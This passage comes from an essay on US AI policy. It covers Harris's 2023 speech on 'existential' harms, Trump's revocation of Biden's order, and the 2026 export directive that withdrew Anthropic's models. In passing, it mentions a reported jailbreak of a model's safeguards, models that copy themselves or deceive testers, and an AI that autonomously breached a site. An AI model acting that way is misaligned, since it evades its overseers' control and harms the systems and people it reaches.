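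On 12 July Harris met ten leaders of consumer, labor and civil rights groups. They included the heads of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labor unions, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against sexual abuse online. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*, they told her about AI scams aimed at older people, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them. In theGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), participants described the meeting as a substantive discussion of how AI affects everyday people.

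*Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* (Gaynor, 2023) notes that Harris spoke there about racial bias and misinformation. Gaynor did not record the question "existential to whom?", but the older man and the threatened woman in Harris's London speech resemble the people those leaders had described.

Harris may also have chosen these cases because she knew the subjects. As California's attorney general she had led prosecutions over the online harassment of women, and as a senator she had taken part in an investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Her experience makes deliberate distraction less likely, but it also suggests that the scientists' warnings changed her message only a little. By November she had added a few sentences about the end of humanity to an argument she had been making since at least May.

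### What she announced

A speaker's measures can show which dangers she takes most seriously. The White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future* lists four initiatives:

- **A US AI Safety Institute,** which Harris said would create rigorous standards for testing whether AI models are safe for public use.
- **Draft guidance on the government's own use of AI,** intended to make sure that federal agencies use it in the public interest.
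- **A declaration on military AI,** which 30 other countries had now joined. It calls for legal review of military AI and for its use to comply with international humanitarian law.
- **$200 million from ten foundations** for work on AI's harms and benefits.

The institute was the only one of the four clearly related to catastrophe, and it could have tested AI systems for bias as easily as for their ability to help make bioweapons. Politico reported that it would work with its British counterpart to prevent catastrophes. Harris said the foundations' money, by contrast, would go toward protecting workers' rights, making AI more transparent, preventing discrimination, encouraging innovation in the public interest and developing international rules.

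The initiatives only loosely matched her four cases. Federal guidance would not directly govern the city and county police forces that make most American arrests, so it might have done little for the young father. Harris also mentioned a program for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, but a patient can lose his healthcare plan without going to a hospital. She also asked Congress to pass laws on AI safety and privacy.

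The speech complicates the idea that Harris desecuritized AI. She applied the language of survival to more dangers than the scientists had, but she asked for standards, guidance and legislation, which are the tools of ordinary politics. The speech does not fit Hansen's idea of replacement either, because Harris still included threats to humanity. Silencing comes closest, because loss of control disappeared from her account of the danger, but her government had never treated that risk as an emergency.

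### Whether one person can face an existential threat

The word "existential" can keep the same meaning throughout Harris's argument if it means "threatening the survival of" whoever she is talking about. An engineered virus might threaten the survival of humanity, and a man who cannot pay for treatment may die. On this reading, "existential to whom?" is a fair question, and it is close to the one securitization theorists ask when they look for the referent object, the thing in danger.

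Harris's other cases use "existential" more loosely. Deepfakes can ruin a woman's life and prison can break up a family, but the woman and the family members usually survive. Harris partly acknowledged this when she said that such threats "feel" existential, but she dropped "feel" when she asked whether each case was not existential. She gave no argument for moving from how a harm seems to its victim to what kind of harm it is.

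Even the patient's case lacks much of what makes extinction a special priority. Extinction would kill everyone, leaving nobody to put it right. An insurer can restore a healthcare plan and a court can free an innocent man, though sometimes too late. A government choosing between dangers needs to know how likely each one is, how many people it would hurt and whether they could recover, and calling them all existential makes these differences harder to see.

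Harris could reply that two of those questions favor her. Present harms are certain because they have already happened, and they may affect a great many people. The victims also have little power to make officials listen. In Hansen's example from Sierra Leone, the money went to the fighters officials saw as a danger. If governments treat only threats to survival as urgent, people with other serious problems have good reason to call those problems "existential."

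*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related argument about poor countries. It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but asks whose livelihood is at stake when rich countries rank them first, and warns of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". This is a good objection to ignoring present harms entirely, but a weaker one to the May statement, since extinction would kill people in poor countries too.

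Harris could have made her strongest point without the word "existential." Governments are responsible for preventing wrongful imprisonment whether or not anyone calls it that, and they can do a lot about it now. She probably used the word because, at the summit, a risk had to be existential to count as serious.

### Democracy and catastrophes that build up slowly

Democracy is a better candidate than the individual cases because it can literally stop existing. It also fits what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. These are mostly harms that people call ethical or social, and none of them seems existential alone. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts this with the usual picture of decisive risk, in which one sudden event, such as an attack by a superintelligent AI, kills humanity or ruins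 its future for good.

AI-generated falsehoods could gradually make it harder for voters to agree on basic facts. Enough of them together might leave a country unable to settle an election or respond to a pandemic, even if no single fake video could do so. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), similarly argues that harm from existing AI can worsen other existential risks as well as hurt people now. If so, a government that protected its citizens from disinformation would also slightly reduce the danger to humanity.

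This would give Harris a much better answer to her critics than an appeal to how a threat feels. But she did not argue that the failure of democracy might endanger the species; she asked whether disinformation was existential "for democracy". She would also have needed evidence that the damage was building toward a point of no return. The 2022 paper describes itself as only a first step and leaves estimates of likelihood to later research. Countries can also recover from losing democracy, as Spain and Chile did after their dictatorships.

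The accumulative view helps less with the patient and the father. Many such injustices might together threaten humanity by destroying public trust in government, but one man's case would be a very small part of that threat.

### Whether one danger crowds out another

Harris's critics worried that talk of bias would draw attention away from extinction. People concerned with present harms had long worried about the reverse, and the better evidence is about their worry.

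*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

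The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they increased the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. The main result suggesting a reduction came from the second experiment, where they lowered the rating of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten. That drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

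If concern works the same way in both directions, hearing about the wrongly jailed father should not have made people care less about bioweapons. This is an inference, because the article concentrates on the effect of existential headlines. The participants also only read a few headlines and answered questions right afterward, whereas officials have limited money, staff and agenda time, and may have to drop one subject to take up another even if they worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

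Both sides also need to show cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by encouraging hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which made people more worried about extinction. Anyone who accuses Harris of distracting the world from catastrophe would likewise need to show that attention to it fell, that her speech was a reason, and that governments did less as a result.

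Events at Bletchley give the accusation little support. The day after her speech, Sunak announced that leading AI companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, described the agreement to members of Parliament in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Officials had presumably been negotiating it for some time, so her speech may have had some effect, but not enough to stop the agreement.

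A politician who wanted public support for AI rules also had a practical reason to talk about present harms. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw several sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

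Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should use everyday concerns to build demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. But their study measured what people found persuasive, not what laws would follow. Voters angry about what a chatbot told a child may get a law on chatbots and children that doesn't require anyone to test whether a model can copy itself.

### How listeners understood her

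The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, led a coalition that thanked Harris for drawing attention to harms AI was doing "right now". People worried about catastrophe were divided. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written when she became a likely presidential candidate in July 2024, treated the speech as a sign that she took the risks seriously. It cited her remark about the existence of humanity and her call for legislation.

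The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023) was scathing. It praised her past work on civil rights but objected that "not everything is about civil rights", because badly programmed AI might kill everyone. It also argued that people already make the mistakes she described, since patients lose their healthcare plans by accident and disinformation is ancient. The second argument is weaker, because one faulty program can repeat a mistake for thousands of patients and AI can make a fake much harder to spot.

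Both reactions are based on things she said, but newspapers found the redefinition more interesting. The New York Times ran the headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", and the White House included it in its list of recommended coverage.

Reading Harris's speech as a rebuke to the British overstates their attachment to a narrow view of safety. Clifford told reporters at Bletchley that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". A week later, when the chair of the parliamentary committee asked him about unacceptable bias in an AI system, he said he thought it was a safety risk. The summit had held sessions on bias, discrimination and election interference as well as on misuse by terrorists. But Clifford also said that how broadly to define "safety" was one of the big questions the summit had left unanswered, so Harris was taking a side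 in a real dispute.

### The next day at Bletchley

When Harris arrived at the summit on 2 November, a reporter shouted a question about whether it would make a difference. "I do. I do," she replied. "We're working together." She did not answer a second question, about whether AI would "exterminate us", according to Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*. Her silence means little, because politicians often ignore shouted questions and she had addressed the subject the day before.

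Harris went further with reporters that afternoon. Her London speech had kept the usual meaning of existential threats and added others, but in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters* (2023), she said people should define such threats "not only by what they may be but who they may harm", and that the definition could differ depending on who was involved. When a reporter asked about disinformation and the coming elections, she answered at length, drawing on her work in the Senate. She conceded that disinformation was not new but said that technology now spread it faster and AI made it harder to recognize. She did not mention bioweapons, cyberattacks or the survival of humanity.

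A second background note, which Green reproduced, also described what she would tell other leaders in the first of her two sessions. In it, the "full spectrum" consisted of threats to "individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy". The list left out humanity as a whole, which had come first in her definition a day earlier. The official may only have shortened the list, and both sessions took place almost entirely behind closed doors. But if Harris said what the note described, then a day after widening the warning, she left out the danger it was about.

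## Whether the response lasted: revocation in 2025 and the measures of 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Seventeen months later, his administration forced an AI company to withdraw two models, a stronger step than anything Biden had tried. What happened to the 2023 measures between those dates is further evidence of how far the government had accepted the warnings.

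When people widely accept that something threatens them, the response tends to become part of law and government. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave the example of dikes in the Netherlands, where nobody has to argue again that holding back the sea is urgent. Each new Dutch government inherits a law, a commissioner and a fund for flood protection.

But a measure can also end or survive for reasons unrelated to the threat. A president may cancel an executive order because a rival signed it, and an office may stay open after the fear that led to it has faded because nobody bothers to close it. So it is more useful to ask which parts of the 2023 response Trump's officials kept and why they ended the rest.

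### What agencies had done by January 2025

On the order's first anniversary, the White House reported that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than a hundred in all. It was assessing its own work, and many of these actions were reports, hires or guidance. Still, agencies had clearly carried out a large part of the order.

Federal agencies had made less progress on the duties most closely related to the scientists' warnings. The Commerce Department had surveyed AI companies but never finished its rules for regular reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published its guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models only in draft, so companies had no final standard for testing these models. The plan for synthetic DNA got further. The White House science office published its screening framework in April 2024. The guidance on federal agencies'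 own use of AI, which Harris had announced in London as a draft, became final in March 2024.

### Why Trump revoked the order

Trump promised in his campaign to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). He repealed it in Executive Order 14148, which canceled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order at item (ggg).

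Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and described existing policies as barriers to innovation. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal of "global AI dominance".

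Neither reason concerned extinction, and Trump did not argue that the danger was imaginary. Someone who feared that AI might kill everyone could have made both complaints. The revocation is therefore weak evidence that he had considered the scientists' warnings and rejected them, and better evidence that the warnings had not gained support in both parties. If Trump had believed that AI threatened human survival, he could have dropped the parts on civil rights and kept the reports on dangerous models.

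Trump kept some of Biden's AI policies when they suited him. Biden's order on data centers for AI, signed six days before he left office, stayed in force until July 2025, when Trump replaced it with his own. Trump also kept some of the work on narrower dangers. In May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the DNA screening framework so that they could verify and enforce the screening. New guidance in April 2025 still required federal agencies to test the AI systems they used if those systems could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

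Otherwise, the administration mostly tried to remove rules. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, lists a July 2025 plan to cut "red tape and onerous regulation" and a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, which Harris had announced in London, outlasted the order. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and could not force companies to do anything, so it relied on agreements with them. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not require the government to publish the results and did not include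 every leading company.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would be the industry's main contact in government for testing AI and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

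The word "demonstrable" covers a model's ability to find flaws in software, which a tester can show, but it excludes human extinction, which nobody can demonstrate in advance. A center that waits for demonstrations can still study early signs of loss of control, such as a model that copies itself or deceives its testers, though Lutnick's announcement did not give these as examples.

CAISI later lost some influence to the intelligence agencies. DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would once have featured much more prominently in an order like the one Trump signed in June 2026. But CAISI still tests models, and its researchers examined the safeguards on Anthropic's models that month. According to Anthropic's account in the Free Press Journal, they found the safeguards "extraordinarily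 strong". CAISI is the best evidence that something from 2023 lasted, although its purpose is now narrower and its name no longer includes "safety".

### What Congress did with Harris's request

Harris had asked Congress for laws on AI safety and privacy. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a general law on the safety of advanced AI nor a comprehensive privacy law. It had addressed one of the four cases in her speech, that of a woman whose partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish such images without consent and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

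This bears out the worry that voters' anger about present harms may produce laws that do little about catastrophe.

Several bills advanced in 2026 without becoming law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technology had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete and called consensus "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also opposed legislation.

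By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Independent organizations would evaluate models.
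- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company released an advanced model. It also relies on independent evaluators.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require meaningful human oversight.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the people who warned of catastrophe in 2023 wanted. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. But it has only one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will also lapse and have to be reintroduced.

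More than three years after the extinction statement, federal law therefore contained no lasting recognition of the danger, although the proposals show that more legislators now take it seriously.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

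Trump's officials first drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days of early access to such models. They planned to have him sign it in front of technology executives in the Oval Office, but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders reportedly stopped the signing. Some objected that the order would slow American companies in their race with China, while others feared that voluntary review would become licensing.

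The version Trump signed on 2 June was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, security agencies would create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

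Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that he could hardly have created one anyway, because he cited no statute that would allow it. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major companies declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the dangers.

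The order treats AI almost entirely as a tool for hacking and for defending against hackers. It does not mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control. A presidential memorandum three days later required AI systems used for national security to be "steerable, and controllable", but this applied only to systems the government adopted.

### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

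On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed licensing, the government sent the company a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

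Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check the company's account.

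The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, in which officials confidentially tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. That regulation covers certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

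It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. If a French engineer in Boston asks Fable a question, she receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Under the regulations, Anthropic would need a license only if it "released" controlled technology to her. The department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

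The regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can work backward from the program to its source code. This weakens one reply the department could make, that foreigners can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Putting model weights on the list of controlled items might have been a firmer legal route. Biden's AI Diffusion Framework would have created a category for them, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

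A company sued over the directive on 23 June. Three days later, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls. The same day, the director of the CIA compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

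### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In his August analysis for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner concluded that these steps together amounted to "de facto licensing". In his view, no company would treat a request as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The administration had reportedly finished its framework by then but refused to publish it. When Conner returned to the subject for Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still secret and the public did not know which models it covered.

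A license usually involves known criteria, an application and a way to appeal. Officials had offered none of these, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused the government's request unless they issued another directive. "Licensing" therefore describes the pressure on companies better than it describes the law. In some ways, the missing procedures make the arrangement worse than a formal license. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a president who decides when companies can sell their products can demand concessions from them, including over the products' output.

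The government later returned to a gentler method. At the end of September, six companies signed a White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". It resembled the 2023 commitments and had no announced penalty for violations, but it corrected some of their weaknesses. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

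### The 2023 order beside the actions of 2026

The differences are clearest if we compare Biden's reporting duties, rather than his whole order, with Trump's order and the export directive:

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Export directive, 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act for company reports; IEEPA for planned cloud rules | No specific statute | Export control law |
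| Compulsory? | Yes, for the reports | No | Yes |
| Power to stop a release? | No | No | In effect, yes |
| Danger named | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks | Foreign military intelligence |

Biden's reporting duties required the most powerful AI companies to answer questions. They were mild compared with the directive from Trump's officials, which took a finished product away from its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

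The comparison also weakens the defense that Biden could do little more without Congress. The 2018 export law already existed when he signed his order, and Trump's officials used it to keep two models off the market for 18 days. But their legal argument was doubtful, even though they could cite a particular model and a reported jailbreak. Biden's officials had only a forecast in October 2023, so a similar directive against GPT-4 would have been much harder to justify.

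### Groundwork or a separate response

One could argue that the mild measures of 2023 prepared the government to take stronger ones later. Biden's order had listed the automatic discovery of software flaws as a sign of a dangerous model two and a half years before officials became alarmed about Mythos. The Congressional Research Service finds some of the tasks in Trump's order similar to those in Biden's. When officials needed Fable's safeguards examined, they had CAISI, whose predecessor had started working with Anthropic in 2024. On this view, reports and voluntary tests were a sensible first step, and the government took stronger measures when it had better evidence.

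The main objection is that Trump's officials had abandoned much of this groundwork. They had ended the reporting duties and rescinded the rule that might have given them clearer authority over model weights. In 2026 they used a different law, gave the main decision to the NSA and measured hacking ability instead of compute. They had also spent more than a year opposing AI regulation before Mythos appeared. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* describes Mythos as a major driver of the government's discussions.

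The timing makes it more likely that the 2026 measures arose separately from the 2023 response. Without Biden's order, Mythos would still have been able to find flaws in important software, and officials would still have had reason to worry. But they would have lacked an established testing center, so the 2023 response probably affected how they assessed the models more than whether they acted.

The directive also responded to a different danger from the one in Yudkowsky's article, and in Sears's terms it was national securitization. Officials barred foreigners from using Fable and Mythos, but would have let Americans continue if Anthropic had been able to tell the two groups apart. Barring only foreigners makes some sense as a defense against espionage or cyberattacks by foreign governments, but little sense as a defense against a model escaping human control, because an American user could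 set off that disaster as easily as anyone else.

The September accord addressed the original warning more directly. The companies agreed to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment", which includes whether a model pursues the goals its makers intend, and to prevent models from hacking other systems. Duball traces the push for the accord partly to a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. People suing OpenAI over the breach argue that the company is responsible even though the AI acted autonomously. The administration relied on voluntary promises to address the danger of AI systems acting on their own, although it used compulsion against the danger from foreign users.
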